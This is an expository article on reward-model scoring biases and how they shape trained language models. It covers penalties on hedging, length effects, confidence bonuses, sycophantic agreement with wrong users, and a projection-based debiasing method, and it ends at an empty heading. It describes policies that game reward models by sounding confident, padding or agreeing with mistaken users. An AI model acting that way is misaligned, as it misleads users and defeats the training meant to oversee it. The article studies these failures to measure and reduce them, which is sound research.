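# Whether reward models score sound and unsound reasoning differently

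## How reward models are trained, and what an asymmetry in their scores would be

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the score, which estimates how much people would approve of the response or how likely it is to be correct. Developers use these scores to train language models because training involves too many responses for people to grade. The language model being trained, called the policy, learns to produce responses that score well, so errors in the reward model can lead to lasting patterns in the policy's responses.

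Some of those errors may involve how reward models score arguments. Suppose a confident tone earned a small bonus when the reasoning was good and a large one when it was bad. Training on those scores would give a policy the strongest incentive to sound confident when its reasoning was bad. Whether real reward models behave this way is an empirical question, and it is somewhat hard to answer because researchers have studied different kinds of scorer, used different tests of good reasoning, and meant different things by "asymmetry".

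### From a human choice to a score

Reward models are typically trained as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters, learned from such pairs, covering about 33,000 prompts, to give the higher-ranked response in each pair the higher score. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned GPT-3 so that its responses scored higher.

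That last step includes a brake. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The reason for the penalty is that the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it learned from. (Their own method drops the separate reward network and trains the policy on the pairs directly. A score survives implicitly, as $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a response.)

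To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that also serves to rank sports teams:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Put differently, the score difference is the log odds that a labeller picks A. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

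$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

with $y_w$ the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. If the chosen response already leads by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31 and the update pushes the two scores apart nearly three times as hard. Nothing in the loss records *why* the labeller chose. Someone who spotted an invalid step and someone who liked the tidier layout contribute the same training signal.

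The meaning of the fitted score then depends on how labellers err. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields the formula. Each response has a single true utility. Each labeller adds a personal bias to each response and picks the response with the larger sum. Across labellers, the difference between the biases on two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, which has mean zero. Individual biases therefore average out, but a preference that most labellers share ends up in the score. If they all add 0.5 to confident answers, for example, the fit cannot separate that 0.5 from quality.

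Sparse data can also introduce such preferences. Sun and his co-authors contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between language models, and where 130 models had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one. One comparison is not enough to determine a score, so the network has to rely on features that the response shares with others. Soundness could be such a feature, but so could length, layout or tone, which are much easier to detect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several of these with simple counts of characters, line breaks, exclamation marks, and the double asterisks that produce bold type. Surface features are properties like these, which can vary while soundness stays fixed.

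The labels used to train reward models are noisy. In the InstructGPT work, labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy. Some of the disagreement arises because many prompts have no single best answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, points out that training gives a policy an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process, and that evaluation by the same labellers will not reveal the exploitation.

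### Why scores compare only within one prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no predicted preference. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write such a shift as a constant $C(x)$ that may differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and his colleagues prove that the shift also leaves the optimal policy in the objective above unchanged, so reinforcement learning gives no reason to remove it.

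A flawed argument about tax policy scoring 2.4 and a sound geometry proof scoring 2.0 is not evidence that a reward model prefers flaws, because the two prompts may carry different constants. A score of 2.0 also has no meaning on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single score is not the probability that a response is correct, and that getting one requires a calibration step. A clean experiment therefore scores sound and unsound responses to the same prompt, or compares the gaps within prompts.

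Sun and his co-authors, however, see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, and argue that labellers should also compare responses to different prompts. A model trained on such data has less freedom in the constant it adds to each prompt's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues note that models trained on a label for each individual response, such as "factual" or "not factual", do not have this problem at all.

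### Preference, outcome and process models, and judges

The preference-trained reward model described so far is the usual kind for general chat. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives Skywork Reward as an example of a Bradley-Terry model trained on curated pairs. Nemotron Reward instead predicts separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Separate ratings are useful here because a single score has to compress every quality into one number, and a high mark for presentation can then hide a low mark for logic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this compression "scalar collapse".

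An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer is correct. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines its ideal score as the probability that the response is correct given the prompt. Training uses a label of 1 or 0 for each response and the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification, so responses don't need to be paired. In the common version, the network predicts this probability at every token (a word or piece of a word), and every token in a response gets the same label. If a solution makes an error in its second line but reaches the right answer by luck, all its tokens are labeled 1, including those in the error. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that this training does not capture reasoning errors. He also notes that a model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect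 answer is still a Bradley-Terry model, a point of confusion in the literature, even though its labels come from an answer key.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Annotators mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the mark from the problem and the steps so far. This gives much denser feedback, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that step labels are harder to collect and that a policy can exploit a badly specified step reward more easily than a check on the final answer.

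Finally, a developer can prompt a general language model to grade or compare responses instead of using a scoring network. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Some developers train language models for this role and call them generative reward models. *RRC* (2026) describes a basic version in which the prompt contains the task and two responses, and the model generates a token that indicates the better one. A judge can also write out its reasons before giving a verdict, and its instructions can tell it to disregard the length or order of the responses, though it may not follow them.

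### Stand-ins for soundness

Reasoning is sound if its premises are true and each step follows from what came before. A valid derivation from a false premise is unsound, and so is a series of true sentences that do not support one another. Experiments on reward models rarely measure soundness itself. They measure a proxy that is easier to label, and the choice of proxy can determine what an experiment can find.

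Checking the final answer is the easiest substitute for checking the reasoning, but it errs in both directions. *Judge Before Answer* (2025), on teaching models to notice false premises in questions, points out that a model can reach the correct answer through a flawed or coincidental chain of thought. Such a response is a flawed positive. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports the opposite case. Biased training had taught models to choose option A in multiple-choice problems, and some worked out the correct number but still selected A, in one instance after explicitly rejecting option A. Grading against an answer key marks these responses wrong, although their reasoning was sound up to the last line.

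Step labels come closer than outcome labels to measuring whether reasoning is sound, but they can still miss a fault in the argument as a whole, such as a missing case in a proof by cases where every written line is true. Human annotators can judge whether a step is valid, but they are expensive, and automatic substitutes often infer a step's quality from the final answer. Math-Shepherd, a widely used method, samples continuations from a step and labels the step by how often they reach the correct result. PRIME derives its step rewards from outcome labels. A bad step can then earn a good label if the policy usually recovers from it, so the "process" score can reward unsound reasoning, just as a score based only on the final answer can.

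Arguments in ordinary prose seldom have an answer key, so researchers can instead use fallacy labels, which tag an argument as, say, an ad hominem attack or a false dilemma. Each label identifies one type of bad inference. The labels do not cover false premises, and an argument can be bad without matching any of them. Borderline cases are also hard to label, such as an appeal to authority, which is a fallacy in some settings and reasonable in others.

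Ratings of argument quality are broader, since a reader can respond to relevance, evidence and logic together. But readers also respond to fluency and to whether they agree with the conclusion. If readers and a reward model both overvalue polish, comparing the model's scores with the readers' ratings may not reveal the bias. Replacing the readers with a language model does not obviously help. *Judge Before Answer* uses one to rate coherence, relevance and whether the steps support the answer, but an argument from a false premise can meet all three criteria.

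All of these stand-ins judge the written text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) stresses that reward models cannot observe the computation that produced a response, so rewarding better-looking reasoning may improve its appearance without changing the underlying process. A sound written argument can therefore be an after-the-fact rationalisation. The difference between the written argument and the process behind it matters a great deal for honesty, but much less for whether a scorer can tell a good written argument from a bad one.

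### Three different asymmetries

**Unequal error rates.** If a scorer accepts 30 of 100 flawed solutions and rejects 5 of 100 correct ones, its false positive rate is 30% and its false negative rate is 5%, so it errs more often on flawed solutions. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports an asymmetry in this direction, which it calls "overcredit bias": process reward models often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. It attributes the bias partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones.

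However, error rates depend on the cut-off. Raising the score required for acceptance lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, so a gap between the two may reflect only an odd choice of cut-off. Preference-trained models have no natural cut-off, because their training leaves the constant added to their scores undetermined. When such a model compares a sound and a flawed response to the same prompt, its only possible error is to rank the flawed one higher, so a different test is usually more informative.

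**Unequal response to a surface feature.** Here the experimenter takes a sound argument and an unsound one on the same prompt, makes the same edit to both, and compares how far each score moves. Take four responses with invented scores, in which the edit replaces a plain tone with a confident one:

| | Plain | Confident | Effect of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
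| Unsound argument | 1.0 | 2.1 | +1.1 |

When both arguments use a plain tone, the sound one scores 1.0 higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 73% chance of winning. If only the unsound argument sounds confident, the sound one scores 0.1 lower and its chance falls by 25 points, to 48%. If only the sound argument sounds confident, the same tone raises its chance by just 4 points, to 77%.

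Some difference between the two effects would be desirable. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gives the ranking that an unbiased and competent reward model should produce, from highest to lowest: a direct correct answer, a hedged correct answer, a hedged incorrect answer and a direct incorrect answer. Confidence should therefore raise the score of a correct answer and lower the score of an incorrect one. In the invented scores it raises both, and raises the incorrect answer's score more. For length, the paper's standard is that padding should not change how often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. So a finding of "asymmetry" is hard to interpret without knowing the feature and the direction.

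The scale of the scores can also create an apparent asymmetry. Outcome reward models usually report probabilities, which compress differences near 1. Adding 1 to a response's log odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 88% only to 95%. If sound arguments start out higher, an effect that is equal in log odds will look larger for unsound ones. Comparing log odds avoids this artefact. A reversal of order, such as the confident unsound argument overtaking the plain sound one, remains on any scale that preserves rank.

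**Selecting the higher-scoring response can favor unsound reasoning even when the bias is equal.** Now suppose a confident tone adds 1.5 to the score of either argument. The sound argument scores 2.0 in a plain tone and 3.5 in a confident one, while the unsound argument scores 1.0 and 2.5. The sound argument keeps its lead of 1.0 when both use the same tone, but a confident unsound argument at 2.5 beats a plain sound one at 2.0. How often that pairing occurs depends on how often each kind of argument is written confidently.

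The simplest way to see the effect is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose half of a policy's responses are sound, and that 20% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones sound confident. Without any bonus, best-of-4 returns an unsound response only if all four are unsound, about 6% of the time. With the equal bonus of 1.5 it returns one 59% of the time, which is worse than picking a response at random. Even if half of each group were confident, so that tone carried no information about soundness, the figure would still be 26%. (False positives do damage under best-of-N for a related reason: the more samples there are, the more chances for one of them to slip through.)

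Selection results alone cannot distinguish this case from the unequal response in the table. Both sets of scores rank the four responses in the same order, from highest to lowest: sound and confident, unsound and confident, sound and plain, unsound and plain. Best-of-N depends only on this order, so it returns the same responses under either set. An experimenter has to edit the tone while holding the argument fixed to tell the two cases apart.

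A result from one reward model may not hold for another. Eisenstein and colleagues trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds and had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. On a summarisation task and a dialogue task, two models pretrained with different seeds gave their highest scores to different responses, out of 16, more than half the time.

The difference between an equal and an unequal bonus matters more in reinforcement learning, because the policy can change how often it uses a tone. If it learns to sound confident all the time, an equal bonus cancels out because every response gets the same 1.5, and the sound argument again wins 73% of comparisons. With the unequal bonuses in the table, the sound argument leads by only 2.2 to 2.1 when every response is confident and wins 52% of comparisons, so the reward model barely favors the better argument.

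## Confidence and length in right and wrong answers

In the invented table above, a confident tone raised the score of an unsound argument more than that of a sound one. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a version of that test on real reward models. They took responses from RewardBench, which supplies a better and a worse response to each prompt, and compared copies of the same response that ended with a high or low confidence rating, such as "Confidence: 9". The reward models consistently scored the copies with high ratings (7 to 10) above those with low ratings (0 to 3), for both better and worse responses. The effect was weaker, but still present, when they left out an instruction asking for a confidence rating.

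So the direction of the effect did not depend on quality. But "better" is a loose standard here, because the two responses in a pair can differ in length and tone as well as correctness. A cleaner test needs answers known to be right or wrong.

### Hedged and direct answers

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on about 27,000 questions with answer keys. Three of the models belong to Skywork's second series and share a training procedure, but they build on different language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, also builds on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, builds on DeBERTa, an older language model. The questions come from GSM8K (school maths problems, here in multiple-choice form), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), 18 BigBench tasks, and PlausibleQA, which rates wrong answers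 by plausibility. The researchers kept the three most plausible wrong answers to each PlausibleQA question.

Each answer had two versions. The direct version reads "The answer is X", and the hedged version opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Under the ranking given earlier (from best to worst: direct correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong, direct wrong), hedging should slightly lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one.

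All five reward models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong answers overall. On GSM8K, the Skywork model built on Llama did so in 99.3% of pairs. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was the Allen model on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

The penalty also lowered the models' accuracy. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, the correct answer won 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 0.6B had the largest drop, at 30.6 points. DeBERTa dropped only 9.4 points, but it was already close to guessing without the hedge. With the correct answer hedged, the direct wrong answer won more than half the time in 15 of the 20 combinations.

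### Does the penalty depend on correctness?

Comparing each answer with its own hedged version shows whether the penalty for hedging is the same for correct and incorrect answers. The table uses figures from Fein and colleagues to show the share of MMLU questions on which the unhedged version scored higher. It splits the correct answers by whether the reward model had ranked the answers to the question correctly when none contained a hedge.

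| Reward model | Wrong answers | Correct answers, question ranked correctly | Correct answers, question ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama 8B) | 97.6% | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Skywork (Qwen 8B) | 93.9% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Skywork (Qwen 0.6B) | 97.1% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| Allen (Llama 8B) | 71.7% | 95.8% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa | 62.4% | 64.1% | 48.6% |

The direct version won more often when the answer was correct and the model had ranked the question correctly (second column) than when the answer was wrong (first column). This held in all 20 combinations. Directness therefore helps right answers slightly more, which is desirable, but the difference is far too small to produce the reversal that an unbiased model would show, where directness would hurt wrong answers. These results don't resemble the invented table, in which confidence helped the unsound argument most.

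How weak the interaction is remains somewhat unclear. A win rate of 98% and one of 99.7% could go with similar score differences or with very different ones, because a win rate counts wins and ignores margins. The average change in score for right and wrong answers would settle this. As things stand, the best description is a large penalty on nearly all hedges plus a small adjustment for correctness. (Labellers who like assertive text may be the source of the penalty.)

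A uniform penalty for hedging can still leave a hedged correct answer with a lower score than a direct wrong one, as can the equal confidence bonus described earlier. An honest policy hedges mostly on questions that are hard for it, and those are probably also the questions on which the reward model favors the correct answer by the smallest margin. The penalty would then reverse the ranking most often on the questions where hedging is most appropriate.

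If reinforcement learning trains the policy never to hedge, the penalty for hedging stops affecting which answer scores highest, but readers can no longer tell the policy's high-confidence answers from its low-confidence ones.

These results cover only one-sentence answers such as "The answer is X", which contain no reasoning that could be sound or unsound. The experiment therefore tests how a reward model combines tone with factual correctness, which it may or may not be able to detect. An opening hedge might matter less in a long argument because it is a smaller part of the text. But a long argument also has many more places to hedge, and a reward model may be less able to detect whether the conclusion is right.

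Fein and colleagues also tested stated confidence, using words instead of Leng's numbers. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which label scored best. They then correlated that label with whether the reward model had ranked the answers to that question correctly. A correlation of 1 would mean that "high" scored best exactly where the model had ranked the answers correctly. The correlations were 0.350 for the Llama-based Skywork model, 0.271 for the Allen model, 0.182 and 0.068 for the larger and smaller Qwen-based models, and 0.001 for DeBERTa. Because every labelled answer was correct, these figures do not show how much a wrong answer gains from the word "high".

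### Long and short solutions

The length test is closer to a test of reasoning because it uses whole solutions to maths problems. Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times, checked the answers, and took one correct and one incorrect solution per problem (171 and 184 words on average). The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be longer, which raised their average to 477 words. Each reward model scored the incorrect solution against both the concise and the verbose correct ones. The table shows how often the correct solution scored higher, and its last column gives the result after the remedy described below.

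| Reward model | Concise correct | Verbose correct | Verbose correct, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama 8B) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork (Qwen 8B) | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork (Qwen 0.6B) | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Allen (Llama 8B) | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

DeBERTa is biased towards longer responses. Its scores did not distinguish the concise correct solution from the incorrect one, so its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution was verbose reflects length rather than skill at maths. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution was longer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect, so that concise wrong solutions score higher than verbose correct ones. This happened in a minority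 of pairs, and even the Allen model, which had the largest drop, scored the verbose correct solution higher 56.2% of the time.

This design includes no verbose incorrect solutions, so it cannot show whether padding lowers the score of a wrong solution more or less than that of a right one. A uniform penalty on length would produce the same table. The correctness check also came before the rewriting, and an 8-billion-parameter model that stretches a solution to almost three times its length may well introduce a mistake, in which case a lower score would be deserved.

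The overcorrection is also almost absent among ordinary solutions. The researchers separately sampled 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem from a small Llama model and correlated length with score within each problem. The correlations were between −0.024 and +0.030 for the four newer models, compared with +0.297 for DeBERTa. So the newer models may penalise deliberate padding much more than the usual variation in length.

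### Subtracting a direction from the score

The remedy changes a reward model's scores without retraining it. It needs a few hundred pairs of texts that differ in the unwanted feature, such as a hedged and a direct version of the same answer. The developer runs each text through the reward model and saves the hidden state $h$ at the last token, a long vector from which the final part of the network, the reward head, computes the score. The developer then averages the hidden states of the hedged texts, subtracts the average for the direct ones, and scales the result to length 1. The resulting vector $p$ is called the difference-of-means direction. It points in the direction that adding a hedge moves the hidden state on average.

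To score a new response, the developer removes the part of its hidden state that lies along $p$:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h-\alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

The unchanged reward head then computes the new score from $h_{\text{null}}$. The strength of the intervention is $\alpha$, and $\alpha=1$ removes the whole component.

It helps to see what this does to the bias. A typical reward head is linear, so the score is $w^\top h+b$ for some fixed $w$ and $b$. Let $d$ be the average effect of a hedge on the score, across the pairs used to find $p$. On those pairs the average change in the hidden state lies entirely along $p$, and the intervention shrinks everything along $p$ by a factor of $1-\alpha$. The new average effect is therefore

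$$d_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,d$$

The average bias on those pairs is exactly zero at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0.5$ it is half its original size, and at $\alpha=1.5$ it is also half its original size but has the opposite sign.

Hedging can have an average effect of zero and still raise the scores of some answers while lowering others. After the intervention at $\alpha=1$, when the reward model had ranked a question correctly, it scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one in 56% to 77% of pairs, depending on the model and question set. When it had ranked the question wrongly, the figure was usually below 50%. The four newer models also scored hedged wrong answers above direct wrong ones in 14 of their 16 combinations of model and question set. This small, desirable interaction existed before the intervention, but a large uniform penalty on hedging hid it. The loss of accuracy on hedged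 correct answers also shrank, from 22.6 points on average to less than 2 for each of the newer models.

For length, the gains were large for the Allen model and the two built on Qwen, and small for the Llama-based Skywork model (67.7% to 69.8%, not statistically significant). DeBERTa fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. This drop counts as a success because the advantage it lost came from length bias, but removing a bias does not give a reward model the ability to recognise good maths.

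The confidence labels were more delicate. Here the researchers removed one direction for each of the three labels and varied the strength:

| Reward model | No change | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1.0$ | $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama 8B) | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| Skywork (Qwen 8B) | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork (Qwen 0.6B) | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
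| Allen (Llama 8B) | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

At full strength, the correlation doubled for the larger Qwen-based model and fell by more than half for both Llama-based ones. Fein and colleagues suggest that a strongly biased model loses mostly bias, while in a better-calibrated model the same directions also carry information about the model's knowledge. At $\alpha=1.5$, the correlation collapsed for every model that had an appreciable correlation to begin with. The best strength differs between models, so a developer would need labelled answers to choose it. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the largest gain, 0.003, is smaller than the margin of error.

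The corrections reduced accuracy only slightly on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark in which a good response has to outscore several worse ones. No single correction lowered the accuracy of any of the four newer models by more than 1.9 points, and the hedging correction lowered it by at most 0.2. Fein and colleagues also formally tested whether performance held up, but the test is less reassuring than these figures because it allowed a loss of up to 5 points. Only about 5 points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so a reward model could pass the test and still drop several places.

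The hedging correction did carry over to this broader material. In 257 cases it changed which response a reward model scored higher, and GPT-5.1 rated the newly favoured responses as expressing more uncertainty than the previously favoured ones (3.3 against 2.4 on a scale of 1 to 10).

However, the length correction seems to have only a modest practical benefit. When each reward model picked the best of 64 GSM8K solutions, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the four newer models barely changed. The method also failed to fix agreement with mistaken users, which seems harder to separate from useful information.

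### Training the reward model to treat confidence differently

Subtracting a direction aims to remove the average effect of confidence. Leng and colleagues instead tried to teach the reward model the interaction it ought to have. Their first method takes a better response $y_c$ and a worse one $y_r$, makes a high-confidence copy ($h$) and a low-confidence copy ($l$) of each, and trains the reward model further on the loss

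$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\big)$$

The first term rewards the model for scoring the confident copy of the better response higher, and the second for scoring the *unconfident* copy of the worse response higher. Retraining worked on the worse responses, where the models now favoured low confidence, but on the better responses they favoured high confidence less strongly than before.

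Leng and colleagues dropped training pairs in which the better and worse responses were too close in quality, partly because in maths such pairs often reach the same answer by different routes. They argue that it would be misleading to discourage confidence in a response whose answer is right. This filtering is sensible if the aim is calibrated answers, but it also tends to exclude right answers with bad reasoning, so the retrained model gets little training in distinguishing confidence in an answer from confidence in an argument.

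The second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training. It removes the confidence statement from the response, scores what is left as $\hat r$, and then computes

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response 1 point above average with confidence 0.9 earns an extra 0.8, and a response 1 point below average with the same confidence loses 0.8. No answer key is needed, because the reward model's own score stands in for quality. The weakness follows directly. If the reward model overrates a flawed argument, this formula pays the policy extra for stating it confidently.

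Retraining the reward model and adjusting the reward both reduced overconfidence in trained policies. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, a Llama 3 8B policy trained with the ordinary reward model and prompts asking for confidence had a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 22.2%. The error fell to 12.1% with the retrained reward model and 4.6% with the adjusted reward, with almost no change in accuracy.

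The same experiments suggest that a biased reward model does not always make a policy overconfident. With direct answers and no confidence prompts in training, the ordinary reward model lowered the Llama policy's calibration error on four of six question sets. When a quarter of the single-turn training prompts included a confidence prompt, the error rose on five of the six, compared with the policy before reinforcement learning. The bias seems to harm calibration most when the policy states its confidence during training and can learn which statements earn more reward.

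Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found something similar with the Llama-based Skywork model, one of the five reward models above. They used it to train a small Llama policy, and the policy's expressed confidence did not change, even though this reward model penalises hedges heavily. When they subtracted a length penalty from the reward, responses became shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU questions did not change.

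They attribute this to the pressure to score well having moved from length to confidence. They used a simple length penalty here, and the projection might behave better. But they count the projection among the fixes that target a single feature, and they prove that one cannot tell from scores on a fixed set of responses, such as the projection's RewardBench 2 results, whether a bias has gone or moved. Finding out where the pressure went requires training a policy on the corrected reward and measuring its confidence, length and accuracy together.

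## Agreement with a user who is wrong

Unlike length and hedging, agreement depends on the prompt as well as the response, so the same answer can agree with one user and contradict another. Agreement is often appropriate, because users are often right. Sycophancy is agreement with the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. A reward model encourages it when agreeing with a mistaken user earns a higher score than correcting them.

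### Convincing errors against corrections

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast on diet myths and from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common false beliefs, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored three kinds of reply: one that argued for the false claim, a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right", and a correction that explained the error.

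The agreeing reply outscored the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. A reward model that rewarded detail and ignored truth would give the same result, so the explained correction is a better comparison. The explained correction usually outscored the agreeing reply, but at the hardest of eight difficulty levels the agreeing reply won 45% of the time. Difficulty was the probability Claude 2 gave that the misconception was true. "Sound can travel through a vacuum" was in the easiest group and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" was in the hardest.

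To produce the agreeing replies, the researchers told a language model to write a deceptive paragraph, sampled 4,096 versions, and kept the one that scored highest on a related reward model. They describe no such selection for the corrections, so the comparison favored the agreeing replies, and the 45% figure is for unusually polished falsehoods. A policy strongly optimized to score well might produce replies like these, but an ordinary one would do so rarely.

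For each misconception, five crowd-workers also chose between the agreeing reply and the explained correction, without looking anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users in the prompts, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. Some of them presumably found the false paragraph convincing or already believed the claim.

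The reward model's errors are ambiguous in the same way. It may have rewarded agreement with the user, or it may have failed to recognise a false claim that it would have scored highly whatever the user believed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends varying the user's position and measuring agreement and correctness separately, which would distinguish the two explanations. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for factual accuracy at the start of the conversation, the same reward model became better at selecting truthful replies, so it could detect some of the falsehoods that it had otherwise rewarded.

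"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also looks for the source of the preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 points, for example from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, although assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. But the regression treats the effect of each feature as separate, so it cannot show whether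 labellers valued agreement more or less when the user was wrong.

### Right and wrong hints

Fein and colleagues separated these cases in the five reward models they tested for hedging. They used multiple-choice questions and had the user add "I think the answer is X", where X was correct or incorrect. They kept only the questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest when the user suggested nothing, so if it then scored a user's incorrect answer highest, the suggestion had changed its ranking.

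| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong user | Agreed with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama 8B) | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork (Qwen 8B) | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork (Qwen 0.6B) | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen (Llama 8B) | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Ideally, a model would agree with 0% of incorrect users and 100% of correct ones. All five models were well above 0% for incorrect users. A high rate of agreement with correct users doesn't show that a model avoids this problem, because the Allen model agreed with nearly every correct user and with most incorrect ones.

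The reward model already ranks the right answer first on these questions, so a correct hint can only leave its choice unchanged or make it worse. The second column therefore doesn't measure the benefit of listening to the user. DeBERTa abandoned the right answer 39.8% of the time just after the user had named it, which can't be deference. Its rankings seem to change whenever the prompt changes, and this instability probably also explains some of its 63.3% agreement with wrong users.

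The filter is also a fairly weak test of whether a model knows the answer. A model that guesses among four options passes a quarter of the time, and one that ranks the right answer first by a tiny margin also passes. Reversing a near-tie after a hint is much more defensible than reversing a confident judgement. Splitting the results by the size of the original margin would show how many errors are of each kind.

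A correct hint can only help on questions that the reward model originally got wrong, and Fein and colleagues report results for these separately. On MMLU, a correct hint led the Allen model to the right answer on 82.6% of such questions, while a wrong hint misled it on 50.0% of the questions it had originally got right. The figures were 45.2% and 21.9% for the larger Qwen-based model, and 35.5% and 34.6% for the smaller one. The four newer models followed correct hints more often than wrong ones in 14 of 16 combinations of model and question set. DeBERTa followed wrong hints more often on all four sets.

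So the newer models do seem to respond to hints differently depending on whether the user is right, and in the desirable direction. But giving the same bonus for agreeing with a correct user as with an incorrect one would produce this pattern too, if the right answer scored only slightly below the top answer on the questions the models got wrong, and well above the other answers on the questions they got right.

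### Why subtracting agreement failed

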